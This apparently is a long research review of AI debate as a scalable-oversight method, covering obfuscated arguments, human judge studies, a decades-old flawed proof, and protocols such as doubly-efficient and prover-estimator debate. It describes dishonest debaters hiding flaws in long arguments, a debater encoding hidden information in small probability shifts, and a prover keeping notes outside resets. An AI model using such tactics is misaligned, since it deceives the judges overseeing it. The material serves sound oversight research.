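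Human debates might understate the problem. According to the same reply, people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, whereas AI systems might be. A dishonest person also has little need for obfuscation in free-form debates, because evasion and ambiguity are easier. The tactic became clearly useful only after the team had ruled out those alternatives.

### Studies of reading comprehension

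Researchers at New York University and their collaborators later tested debate on larger numbers of human judges. They used QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 writers argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, using short extracts from the story as support. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. All could look at the story, some also saw the extracts, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments.

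The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Accuracy was 62.5 to 70.2 percent with the story alone, 72.3 to 74.0 percent with the extracts, and 67.7 to 71.7 percent with the arguments added, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong answer. The writers had worked separately, so neither side answered the other.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and allowed five minutes for each judgement. They used the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32 and let them decline to answer. Under the milder of two incentives to abstain, judges chose correctly 74.8 percent of the time with only the story and extracts, 72.8 percent after seeing the arguments, and 72.2 percent after the counter-arguments. None of the differences between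 seeing and not seeing arguments was statistically significant.

A more interactive form of debate gave a better result. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of NYU's debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The judge could not read the story, only the debaters' statements and the passages they quoted, which the software verified. After each round, the judge could ask questions, and either end the debate or continue with a small score penalty.

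Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was correct half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and 74 percent of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers had added consultancy partway through the study, when the group of debaters had changed. When an AI model argued instead of people, they found no significant difference between the two methods.

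Most of the mistakes in these debates had ordinary causes. Judges reached about 25 wrong verdicts. In 46 percent of those, the honest debater had failed to use an important piece of evidence, and in 25 percent, the judge had stopped after one round. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52 percent of wrong verdicts. Michael and colleagues describe this as obfuscating the evidence, but it differs from an obfuscated argument because the consultant had read the relevant passage and kept quiet about it, and an opponent could have quoted it.

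Reading comprehension gives a dishonest debater few chances to obfuscate. The stories in this study averaged about 28,000 characters, so an honest debater could read the whole story and look for a passage that contradicted a false claim. In the physics debates, the flaw could lie in a chain of reasoning that nobody had fully worked out. Michael and colleagues accept that harder questions might lead to arguments too complex for the judge to follow, and that their debaters may have missed better dishonest strategies. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research plan from Anthropic and NYU that abandons the tree structure and lets debates end undecided, partly to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments.

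More recent studies have also found that debate can help human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to assess claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in 448 debates between AI systems, and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in 448 consultancies. The advantage of debate was clear among people with mainstream views, but smaller and not statistically significant among sceptics. The debaters could cite scientific sources, so, as with the stories, an opponent could answer many false claims by pointing to a text.

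*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, which are closer to the kind of question OpenAI's team had chosen. The study was designed so that judges would not already know the answers. Human judges corrected their views through debate, while weaker AI models acting as judges did not.

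## Can a judge tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one?

Obfuscated arguments would do little harm if judges could recognise and ignore them. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to do this, because some honest arguments look the same to a judge. Suppose Bob is defending a conclusion that both debaters know is true. His argument has so many steps that a few mistakes could overturn it, and nobody could find those mistakes by searching at random. Alice, now the critic, says the argument contains a fatal flaw but that she cannot find it.

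Their case for thinking that the judge cannot separate the two situations has four premises:

1. Some true conclusions need long conjunctive arguments.
2. Spot checks give the judge almost no information, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is nearly every step of the obfuscated one.
3. The debaters say the same things in both situations. One says that there is probably no flaw, and the other says that there is probably a flaw somewhere.
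4. Nothing else available to the judge separates the two.

If all four premises are true, the judge has to trust both arguments or neither. Most replies to Barnes and Christiano dispute the last premise, though the other three also have limits.

### Long arguments and spot checks

Kovařík and Carey give a formal example of a true answer that takes a long time to defend. The answer to a question is yes only if all K features are present. An honest debater arguing for yes has to reveal all K, while an opponent arguing for no only has to avoid revealing any. For example, if a ship is fit to sail only when 500 parts are sound, the honest debater has to go through all 500.

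Other true conclusions are easier to defend. Barnes and Christiano would still trust an argument small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it contained many flaws. In the earlier example of 99 papers, an argument that cited 90 in support would be robust, since at least 41 of those 90 would have to be discounted before the supporting papers were no longer a majority. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither small nor robust.

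A judge learns little from spot checks of a long argument. Suppose the judge thinks an argument of a million steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. If the judge checks 1,000 steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50 percent to 50.025 percent. To reach 95 percent, the judge would have to check about 947,000 steps. And if the judge misjudged about one step in 100, every 1,000 checks would turn up around ten apparent flaws, whether or not the argument was sound.

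Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who could make that many checks could skip the debate and have both sides write out their arguments in full. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument relies on a debate reaching the same result as a much longer process that is impractical to run. The paper treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason this might fail, because the full process would expose their flaws and the debate might not.

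The debaters' own statements are just as hard to use. In the factoring example, Bob says that one of Alice's claims must be false because his own argument is sound. Alice can likewise say that the proof behind his primality test must contain a flaw because her argument is sound. As Barnes told Filan, both debaters can claim to know that the other's argument has a flaw that would take too much computation to find.

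### Possible warning signs

The judge might ask how a debater came to believe the conclusion. Alice makes up her steps after she knows which answer she has to defend, so they have little to do with her reasons for believing anything. The judge could reject arguments like hers if honest debaters always gave their real reasons, but according to Barnes and Christiano, even an honest debater may be unable to. Experts often reach conclusions through intuitive shortcuts, which in a debate they have to either justify or replace with a full argument. Bob may believe that RSA-2048 is composite only because the people who published it said they had multiplied two primes, even though the proof he gives the judge uses a lemma and a primality test.

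Length is another possible warning sign, since an obfuscated argument has to be long enough to hide its flaw. But the honest argument trees in the physics debates were also long, so a length limit strict enough to exclude Alice's arguments would exclude many honest ones too.

A more promising idea is to treat a capable critic's failure to find a flaw as evidence that the argument is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the critic would be to find a flaw if there were one. Suppose the judge initially gives the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound. If the critic would find a flaw nine times out of ten, a failed search raises that chance to about 91 percent. If the critic would find it half the time, the chance rises to 67 percent, and if only once in 1,000 times, it stays at about 50 percent.

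The judge can estimate this chance for the proof behind Bob's primality test, which, as Barnes told Filan, is not very long. But Barnes and Christiano add a condition that rules out such easy cases. The two arguments are indistinguishable only if the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the critic would have found a flaw if there had been one. The critic might really have missed it, or the honest debater might not know whether the critic would have found it. The honest debater might also know that the critic would have found it, but only from having seen many similar arguments, and so have no explanation to give the judge. The case for indistinguishability therefore depends on how often this condition holds, which nobody has measured.

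### Suspicions that an expert cannot explain

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's account suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that it would always work. An expert may find Alice's argument suspicious, but that doesn't help unless the expert can explain why to the judge. The expert may only be able to say that they have solved many physics problems and feel that this approach will get messy.

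Barnes gave Filan an example in which one debater says that a certain kind of problem is easier to solve correctly with conservation of energy than by adding up forces. The debater has no logical argument for this but has tried both methods many times. The other debater claims to have had the opposite experience. The judge cannot settle the matter without going through all the problems the two have tried.

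Barnes added that she might notice something odd about a needlessly complicated argument in mechanics because she has some idea of what a normal one looks like, but that she would have no idea in quantum physics. A judge overseeing an AI system that knows far more than they do would often have the same problem.

Barnes and Christiano hoped that another method, imitative generalisation, might eventually cover this kind of knowledge. The system would search for written instructions that people found plausible in advance and that also fitted the training data, rather than defending a rule of thumb afresh in every debate. In Barnes's example, every husky in a collection of dog photographs stands in snow. A model trained in the usual way might learn to call any snowy picture a husky. Instructions to look for snow would fit these photographs, but anyone who knew what a dog was would consider them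 a strange way to identify a breed and would prefer instructions that described a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf.

Similarly, instructions for solving physics problems could include the observation that energy arguments tend to work better, and debaters could refer to those instructions. But Barnes said that she and her colleagues had no version that seemed likely to work in practice. A central difficulty is writing down what a large neural network has learned in a form people can understand, without making the system much harder to train.

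### A wrong proof whose flaw nobody could find

Barnes and Christiano mention that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years. In one well-documented case, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a proof in 1991 about ∞-groupoids, which are algebraic structures that can record the paths within a shape, the ways of deforming one path into another, the ways of deforming those deformations, and so on. They claimed that a relatively simple kind of ∞-groupoid, in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly, could describe every shape if one ignores differences that stretching and bending can remove.

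In *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* (1998), Carlos Simpson argued that no strict 3-groupoid could describe even an ordinary sphere. He showed that if two propositions in Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper were true, one of its central conclusions had to be false, but he did not identify a faulty step in their proof. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* summarises this as showing that either their paper or Simpson's must contain an error.

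Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalled that he had been sure his proof was right until the autumn of 2013. He and Kapranov had once considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson could not show where the mistake was, so it was unclear which side had made one. Other researchers had enough doubts to avoid using the result, but none of them challenged the two men. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*, Voevodsky accepts that the theorem itself is "plainly wrong", not just incompletely proved.

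The faulty step was not found until 2020, 22 years after Simpson's paper and 29 years after the original proof. In *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry wrote that mathematicians largely accepted Simpson's paper, but that as far as he knew the location of the mistake was still unclear. He traced the general problem to the diagrams the proof relied on, and explained in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018) that Kapranov and Voevodsky had underestimated how complicated these could be. Hadzihasanovic located the mistake in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020). A sentence in the proof of one lemma asserts that a series of elementary changes will turn one diagram into another, and he gave a counterexample.

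The case supports much of Barnes and Christiano's reasoning. Simpson had good reason to think the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong, and each side could reasonably suspect the other of a mistake. The published proof was only 18 pages long, so length would have been a poor warning sign. Hadzihasanovic says that Simpson could not find the mistake because the subject was notoriously intricate and the proof gave few details.

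However, mathematicians came to favour Simpson's paper before anyone had found the false step in the other. Simpson noted that several other mathematicians had already established closely related results, so the case against the theorem did not rest on his paper alone. An honest debater might win in the same way, by giving the judge a separate argument for the right answer that is easier to check. But the judges here were specialists with years to think about it, and a layperson with ten minutes could not have compared the two papers.

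The parallel with debate is also imperfect because Kapranov and Voevodsky believed their own result, whereas both debaters know that the conclusion of an obfuscated argument is false.

Some errors last for years because nobody looks for them. Voevodsky describes a false lemma in a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars without noticing the mistake. He found it only in 1999 or 2000, while he was lecturing and Pierre Deligne was checking every step. He concluded that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. The lemma is weaker evidence for obfuscation, because careful checking exposed the mistake.

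### How much the failures count against debate

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnes and Christiano in January 2021 that their results did not discourage him much. The physics puzzles were meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in the subject. Even people who could solve a puzzle one way often could not assess a different solution. Debaters who knew their subject thoroughly might do better, and a few weeks of practice on such puzzles might enable leading physicists to refute the misleading arguments, but nobody had tested this.

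Ngo also pointed out that the debaters could not test their claims by making predictions. He wrote that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics until they also began to check their ideas against observations. In the debate about the ball on a string, a video of a real ball would show whether it sped up, so nobody would have to find the flaw in the argument that it did.

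Ngo also thought that Barnes and Christiano were asking too much of debate. They wanted it to draw out everything a model knows, but even a fully cooperative person has knowledge they cannot put into words. A method that reliably drew out part of a model's knowledge would still be useful. Researchers already knew that debate would fail on some problems, such as cryptographic ones, so he thought the important question was how many of the most interesting problems were like that. He was hopeful because harmful actions have consequences that people can check, and because avoiding a disaster only requires debate to be accurate enough to detect one.

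Ngo's points about expertise and practice are reasons to repeat the experiments, but they don't show what the result would be. His point about predictions is stronger, but it applies best when a test is easy and harmless. If a plan's bad effects would appear only after someone had carried it out, the judge would have to rely on argument or indirect tests.

### The cost of rejecting doubtful arguments

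A cautious judge could reject every argument that might contain a flaw nobody can find. This would protect soundness, because Alice could no longer win with an obfuscated argument. But it would reduce completeness, because Bob would also lose whenever his only argument for a true claim was long and depended on every step being correct.

The cautious rule would also give Alice an easy new tactic that doesn't require building an obfuscated argument. Whenever Bob defended a true claim at length, she could say that there was a flaw somewhere, and the judge would have no way to rule it out.

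Rejecting a claim is cautious only when doing nothing is safe. If Bob argues that a change to a program is safe and the judge rejects his argument, the developers can keep the old version and lose only the benefits of the new one. But if he argues that a program already in use has a security hole, rejecting his argument leaves the hole open.

Accepting only short or robust arguments would also affect training. Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that rewards a model for reporting whatever information it has. Under this rule, a model would not be rewarded for reporting a true conclusion that it cannot defend with such an argument, and it may earn more reward by giving a less accurate answer that is easier to support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed a protocol that aims to recover some of these conclusions. Under certain stability assumptions, it lets an honest debater win with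 about as much computation as the opponent uses.

### The same problem in amplification

In amplification, copies of a model answer the parts of a larger question. There is no dishonest debater, but Barnes and Christiano expected obfuscation to limit this method too. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a breakdown of the question that includes parts the model does not know how to answer.

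Many questions are easy to split into smaller ones. In an example that Barnes gave Filan, someone deciding where to go on holiday might ask which climates they like, what the flights cost and whether their passport is ready. One copy can look up the flights while another looks up the climates. But suppose the person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime, so they divide the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and ask a copy about each. No copy can find a factor in its range, and each would be right to say that there probably isn't one. If the person treats these 1,000 replies as certain, they will wrongly conclude that the number is prime, even if every copy is honest and almost every reply is correct.

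A different decomposition would have worked, because the copies could have answered whether a certain primality test is reliable and whether RSA-2048 passes it. According to Barnes and Christiano, a person cannot always tell a decomposition that leads to the right answer from an obfuscated one that leads to the wrong answer without unpacking the whole tree of questions. The error can also spread, because each new version of the system learns from the combined answers.

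## Writing the whole argument out

In a recursive debate, Alice commits to only a few large subclaims at a time, and she doesn't write the steps beneath a subclaim until Bob picks it. The simplest remedy for obfuscation is to make her write out the whole argument first, in steps small enough for the judge to check individually. Bob then points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step.

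A reader of Barnes and Christiano's account suggested a similar rule, under which both debaters would first write a detailed argument in language the judge could follow. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down.

An obfuscated argument needs claims that neither debater can settle, such as whether some range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. In a recursive debate, Alice can assert such a claim and leave its support for later. She cannot do this when the whole argument is written out, because every step is already a leaf, meaning a claim that is not broken down further. Bob can check the leaves in order, and if the conclusion is false he will find a false one. This takes computing time, but he does not have to guess where the flaw is.

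In the factoring example, to argue in full that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to rule out every prime below its square root, which would take more than 10³⁰⁰ lines. Bob's argument that the number is composite needs a short proof of Fermat's theorem and one long calculation, which takes about 1.5 billion single-digit multiplications by ordinary long multiplication and division. No person would read all that, but a computer can easily write it. If Alice offered a shorter false proof instead, Bob could find the false step by checking each one.

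### Why bounded debaters are limited to MA

This remedy requires the debaters to work through the whole human-judgeable argument. In the logical construction with 20 levels, a recursive debate needed only 20 new statements from Alice. Now she has to write out all 1,048,576 leaves, and Bob has to check them. A computer could manage a million leaves, but each further level doubles the number, and at 100 levels there would be about 10³⁰.

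Debaters limited to polynomial time can be sure of finding flaws only in arguments of polynomial length, which they can read from beginning to end. In a larger argument, Bob may not be able to tell which path leads to the flaw, and a debate along one path then proves very little. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that bounded debaters can be trusted only on questions in MA, where an efficient checker goes through a written proof.

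If both arguments are written out, a model trained to imitate a human judge could check them without any debate. Debate still has one advantage, which is that it can put the disputed step to a real person when the model may be wrong about it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem that formalises this advantage. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The paper is mainly concerned with how much human judgement is needed when every line of a document may matter. It notes that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars.

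They treat a task as a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which call for human judgement. They model this judgement as an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions but whose workings nobody can examine. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam performance after at least six weeks, and analyse the results. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so if the search found 5,000 studies, checking one answer would require at least 5,000 human judgements.

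The debate replaces these with a single check:

1. **Transcript.** Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Wherever they call for human judgement, she writes the answer she predicts a person would give.
2. **Challenge.** Bob names one step that he says is wrong and lists the earlier steps it depends on.
3. **Check.** The judge reads those steps and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the disputed step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

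The proof is short. If Alice's answer is right, she can write the true transcript, and any challenge will fail. If her answer is wrong, at least one step in her transcript must be wrong, because a transcript in which every step followed correctly from the earlier ones would end in the right answer. Bob can find the mistake by carrying out the instructions himself.

If human judgements are consistent, the honest side wins every time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. For a task that takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly more than doing the task itself. The number of questions people must answer stays constant however large T becomes.

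Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version that uses repeated halving. Bob always knows which half is wrong because he can run the whole computation himself. Halving is therefore safe as long as the debaters can run the full computation.

The theorem also covers tasks in which Alice must come up with a plan and argue that it will work, provided that extensive human checking could verify the argument. It assumes that an honest debater already has a good plan and argument to present, so training has to produce a model that can find them.

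During training, people answer the judge's questions, while the debaters rely on predictions of what people would say. Once the system is in use, no person takes part, and the developers accept Alice's answer unless Bob points to a flaw. The debaters must therefore predict human judgement very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough, and whether the method would still work if people were wrong about some questions.

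### When people disagree about a step

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. In a second version of the protocol, Alice gives the probability that a randomly chosen person would answer yes. She might say, for example, that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in a particular study. The transcript still can't continue without a definite answer, and if Alice could choose that answer, she could steer the result while keeping every step plausible.

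The debaters therefore produce the outcome together. Each picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, 0.62 and 0.85 add to 1.47, which gives 0.47. Since this is below 0.75, the transcript records that the study has a flaw. If one debater chooses at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

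Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many people and decides for Alice if the proportion who say yes is close enough to her probability. If Bob never stops the debate, the last line of the transcript determines the answer.

Because "close enough" allows small errors, Alice might be slightly wrong at every step and still reach a very different conclusion. The theorem rules this out by requiring the task to be *K-Lipschitz*. Suppose the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every question the task might put to people. The probability that the whole task ends in a yes must then change by less than K times δ. In symbols, where M is the task and O and O′ are two sources of human answers:

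|P(M ends in yes with O) − P(M ends in yes with O′)| < K × the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of combining a population's answers. Averaging is stable. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 percent chance of answering wrongly, the expected average changes by at most 0.1 percentage points. Asking whether the number of yes answers is odd is very unstable, because a single wrong answer reverses the result. With the same error rate, the result would be wrong about 43 percent of the time.

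For a K-Lipschitz task, an honest debater can win with a probability of at least three fifths, and repeating the debate makes errors rarer. The number of human judgements grows with K² but does not depend on T. The constants in the proof are very large, however. It sets d = 150K and has the judge collect 192 × d² × log 100 answers to the disputed question. For K = 1:

- d = 150, so d² = 22,500
- 192 × 22,500 = 4,320,000
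- 4,320,000 × 4.605 (the natural logarithm of 100) ≈ 19.9 million

The judge needs so many answers because Alice loses if her figure differs from the sample by as little as 1/600 (about 0.17 percentage points). For K = 10, the number rises to about two billion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to make these constants small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would reduce the 19.9 million to about 3.3 million. They also wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof with different constants, and they advise readers to trust those constants if in doubt. Even so, the theorem describes how the required work grows, and a developer could not use it to decide how many people to hire. If people answered every question themselves, they would make at most one judgement per step, so with the published constants, the debate saves no human judgements until a task has about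 20 million steps.

The tolerance for small errors also gives Alice some freedom in the probabilities she states. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a debater that shifts its stated probabilities by amounts too small to affect its chance of winning. The pattern of shifts can carry information about a subject the judge never asked about, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict may still be correct. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent deviations over several rounds, which limits this tactic but gives the judge more work.

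### Arguments too long to write

Doubly-efficient debate still requires Alice to write out the human-judgeable argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, published in June 2024, explains why writing it out may be impossible even when an AI system can solve the problem quickly.

According to the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard model of a computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI system's reasoning are both computations, so writing out the system's reasoning in steps a human can judge should make it only polynomially longer. That increase can still be enormous. If the number of steps is cubed, for example, 10,000 steps become a trillion.

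Rules of thumb learned from data could create a gap of this kind. A model may apply such a rule in a moment, while fully justifying it would take about as many steps as there are items in the model's training data. A debate that is efficient relative to that full justification would be useless in practice.

To study this gap, the post adds a second oracle, which represents what the AI system can work out with its learned shortcuts. It can answer every question that people can and some that they cannot. Each of its answers can be broken down into steps that people can judge, though there may be a great many steps. Alice would have much less work if she expanded only the answer that Bob disputes. But she can claim to know the answers to questions that neither oracle can answer, and obfuscated arguments then become possible again.

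The post suggests that Bob might expose such a claim by testing Alice. Suppose she says she can tell whether any given range of numbers contains a factor of RSA-2048. Bob multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. He knows the answer because he chose the primes, so he can catch her if she gets it wrong. The post calls a problem with a hidden solution like this a trapdoor instance.

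This method works only if Bob can make problems whose answers he knows and Alice cannot tell them from the problems in the real debate. Factoring problems can meet both conditions, because Bob can make them by multiplying primes, but some other problems do not. In a proof-of-work puzzle, for example, Bob receives a random string and must find a second string such that a scrambling function, applied to both, produces a rare result. He cannot start with a solution and work backwards, because the function is designed to prevent this. If the puzzle instead allows any target result, he can choose both strings, run the function and use the output as the target.

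A reader also objected that the fresh copy could admit that it does not know the answer to Bob's test, while the original Alice keeps claiming to know it in the real debate. The reply was that the method does need some way to show that the two problems are equally hard, and that nobody knew how to state this condition usefully. It also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, which became prover-estimator debate.

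### How little the judge needs to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the judge's work further in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In the circuit example, Bob named the faulty gate, so the judge had to read only about 23 bits.

Their main result applies the same idea to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate, the judge might have to read a long transcript and do a long calculation to reach a verdict. Here, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The number of bits the judge reads then grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length.

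Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE/poly, the judge can read just a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by allowing a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the question. They also show that the judge cannot do much better. If every bit of the question might change the answer, the judge must be able to reach all n of them. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each location based on the earlier results, can reach fewer than 2^q locations, so a million-bit question needs about 20 reads. Choosing locations at random could save at most a few reads.

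The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. The paper leaves open what happens when their computation is limited, and how many questions about human values a judge would need to ask. The protocol reduces how much the judge reads, but it makes the debate longer because Alice has to write down every intermediate value, so the debaters still face a length limit.

### Using one AI system instead of two

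Debate also relies on one of the two AI systems arguing for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a judge could use a single untrusted system instead. Computer scientists have powerful methods for checking a single untrusted prover, but the best-known ones require a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, so they generally do not work when some steps depend on an oracle such as human judgement. A result *relativises* if it still holds whichever oracle the computation can consult.

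No single-prover method can do this efficiently for every computation. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. It uses computations whose result depends on every oracle answer being correct. With no opponent to point to a false answer, the judge would have to check every answer.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the problem to *ε-robust* computations, whose result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If ε is 1 percent, a prover defending a false result must falsify more than 1 percent of the answers, and 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

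The judge must also check that the prover asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. This is difficult because later questions may depend on earlier answers. In one protocol, the prover starts by sending short summaries (checksums) of its questions and answers, which make it hard to change the record later to suit the judge's checks. The prover then uses existing proof methods to show that the rest of the computation is correct. In the most efficient protocol for robust computations, the number of oracle questions is proportional to 1/ε. Its guarantee covers only dishonest provers limited to polynomial time. Other versions also cover provers with unlimited computation but require more work from the judge.

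Another protocol needs only one oracle question. It does not require robustness, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula regular enough that a false version would differ from the true one almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues show how to convert a database into this form, but no such formula is known for human judgement.

Obfuscated arguments are, almost by definition, not robust. If one false leaf among a million can overturn the conclusion, ε must be less than one in a million, and the judge would need at least a million checks. Barnes and Christiano had already considered an argument trustworthy if it could fail only through many flaws. Chen and colleagues show how to check computations with this property efficiently without a second AI system.

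They argue that robustness is a reasonable requirement because people make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few human answers means little. They also suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes, but it does not make a conjunctive argument robust in their sense. If 101 people answer each of a million questions, a dishonest prover can still reverse the result by falsifying 51 of the 101 million answers, or about one in two million.

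*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking robust computations by using developers' ability to save and restore an AI model's state. The prover computes a long proof without sending it. To read a bit of the proof, the judge returns the prover to its state just after it finished computing and asks for that bit. The prover has no memory of earlier requests, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination uses saved copies for a similar purpose.

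The number of oracle questions is again roughly proportional to 1/ε. After reading the description of the computation once, the judge can check each new result in time that depends on ε and the lengths of the input and output. The guarantee holds even if the prover has unlimited computation, but fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the judge does not reset. An AI agent that can write to an outside file or website might be able to store such notes.

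Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a simple classifier that guessed a digit from six visible pixels. The computation showed the classifier many random selections of pixels from the same image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. Across computations with between 256 and about 67 million oracle questions, the judge typically needed about 76. The judge became faster than running the computation directly at around seven million questions, and took about an eighth as long at the largest size.

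The majority vote makes this an especially favourable case. The protocol gave a false result less than one chance in a trillion of passing. The judge can be that sure after only 76 checks if about three in ten answers would have to be wrong to change the vote. The prover also has to carry out the whole computation before the judge can check any of it, and in the largest tests the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. Rewinding therefore does not remove the length limit.

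## Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate and the single-prover methods all require a debater to work through the whole argument. Prover-estimator debate goes back to following one path through the tree, but gives Bob an easier job than finding the flaw. He estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* sets out the protocol. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote the first version (June 2025), and Chen, Li and Xun joined them for a corrected version (July 2026).

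### The rules

Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator. They start with an agreed rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if all of its subclaims are true" or "if most of them are". Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
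2. She breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true, which may depend on how the earlier subclaims turn out.
4. A computer uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" for each subclaim, then applies the agreed rule to get a result for the current claim. Alice gains or loses points depending on how this result compares with Bob's earlier probability.
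5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last round, the judge rules on the one remaining claim. Alice gains or loses points on that verdict in the same way, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a 70 percent chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.3 points if the claim comes out true and loses 0.7 if it comes out false. If 70 percent was the right figure, she breaks even on average, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7. She gains on average only if Bob's figure is wrong and she knows in which direction. If she says the figure is about right, she scores zero.

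The random draw checks whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his old one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a simplified account in which the judge makes this check. In the formal protocol the check is a calculation, so a person decides only the last claim. If deciding that claim requires evidence from Alice, a copy of her that has not seen the debate supplies it, much as in cross-examination.

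In earlier recursive debates, Bob chose which subclaim to debate next, and obfuscation worked because he did not know which one contained the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice makes that choice, and she has to find a subclaim to which Bob has assigned the wrong probability. If neither of them can find the flaw, she cannot find such a subclaim, and she loses.

In the factoring example, Alice claimed that RSA-2048 had no prime factor on either side of some number X. Bob can now answer with even odds. Alice cannot gain from this unless she knows more about where the factors lie than anyone can work out. Brown-Cohen and Irving give a more ordinary example, a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, though even the programmer may not know where they are. Bob can express that suspicion in his probabilities without identifying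 a faulty line.

### Ten subclaims and one hidden flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One of them is false, and neither debater can do better than guess which. Bob knows that the main claim is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He then says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and gives each a 10 percent chance of being the false one.

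The computer's draw always makes one subclaim false, so the main claim is always false, which matches Bob's estimate of zero. For this to happen, his probabilities must be able to depend on each other. If he had given each subclaim an independent 90 percent chance of being true, all ten would be true in about 35 percent of draws, and Alice could have profited by saying his estimate of zero was too low.

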